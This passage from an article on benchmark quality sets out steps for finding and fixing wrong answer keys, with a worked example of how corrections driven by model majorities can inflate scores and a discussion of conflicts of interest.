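3. Compare the answers with an outside source, such as an official database, a textbook or a calculation that anyone can repeat. A majority of models is weak evidence, since the key was right in almost two-thirds of the cybersecurity cases where they outvoted it. The source should be quoted next to the finding, so that a reader can see whether it supports the point in dispute.

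4. Let a person decide. The model's findings can shorten the work. In the cybersecurity audit, reviewers could have concentrated on the 345 questions where GPT-5.4 found the key wrong or was uncertain, and checked only a sample of the 653 where it found the key right. The person should also be able to conclude that the question is at fault, as in the case with two official severity ratings, or leave the matter open.

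5. Regrade every model with the corrected key and publish what changed. If only the reference has changed, the judge can grade the stored responses again. If the wording of the question has changed, the models have to answer it again. Regrading can matter a great deal: Truong and colleagues cite an earlier revision of GSM8K in which DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-last place to second.

Nobody has tested the five steps together, so their combined precision and recall are unknown. The fourth step is the most expensive, and it may need several specialists for HLE-level questions.

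Corrections can introduce new errors. Zhang reworded a question about a company's total debt to include "all debt plus all lease liabilities". This settled whether leases counted but raised a new doubt about $41 million of short-term borrowing that appeared only in a note. In another case, two rounds of review had concluded that a document contained no example of what the question asked about, but an automatic count then found one. If the correction had gone through, the answer key would have accepted a wrong answer. Zhang therefore published each original item beside its correction, usually with the page or arithmetic that justified the change.

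### Do corrections favour the models being tested?

The main objection to this kind of search is that it moves the answer key toward the answers models already give. As in the HLE audit, correcting mainly the errors that lower models' scores can make those scores too high.

Suppose 60 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions have wrong references. On 40 of these, most models give the right answer, so the search finds them. On the other 20, most models give the same wrong answer as the reference. One model always agrees with the majority on the 60 questions, and another answers all 60 correctly. Each model is right on 752 of the remaining 940 questions. The judge always follows the reference.

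| Model | Original key | After correcting the 40 | Fully correct key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the majority | 77.2% | 81.2% | 79.2% |
| Right on all 60 | 75.2% | 79.2% | 81.2% |

The correction removes two-thirds of the errors, but it moves the first model's score from two points too low to two points too high. The second model is better, yet it scores two points lower than the first both before and after the correction. Only the random sample in the first step could reveal the remaining 20 errors.

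The objection is strongest if the majority's answer replaces the key's. In the cybersecurity audit, that would have fixed 238 wrong references but made 653 correct ones wrong. Checking official sources prevented this. But GPT-5.4, which did the checking, was also one of the ten models whose votes produced the flags, so it sometimes had to decide whether its own answer was right. The human review gives some reassurance, though it covered only 50 findings. None of this affected the audit's comparison of model rankings, because Berriche and colleagues kept the original keys for it.

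Zhang's corrections carry a greater risk of bias, because a single system's answers determined which references were checked. Systems that read documents in a similar way probably gain most from the corrected answer key. Zhang also works for PageIndex, which develops document-search software, so has an interest in how such systems score. Zhang left the 95 unproven cases unchanged, which limits the bias because the system's confidence alone was not enough to change a reference.

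Removing disputed questions avoids crediting models for a shared mistake, but it can still raise their scores if they tend to get those questions wrong. *Jais 3* reports that the Jais team published the items it discarded from its Arabic benchmarks along with the cleaned sets, so readers can check whether its AI judges removed sound questions.

A benchmark's organisers could reduce the bias further by using models they do not intend to rank to flag questions. This would remove the most direct conflict of interest, although models from different developers still share some mistakes. The experts who decide could also compare the answers without knowing which came from the key and which from the models.
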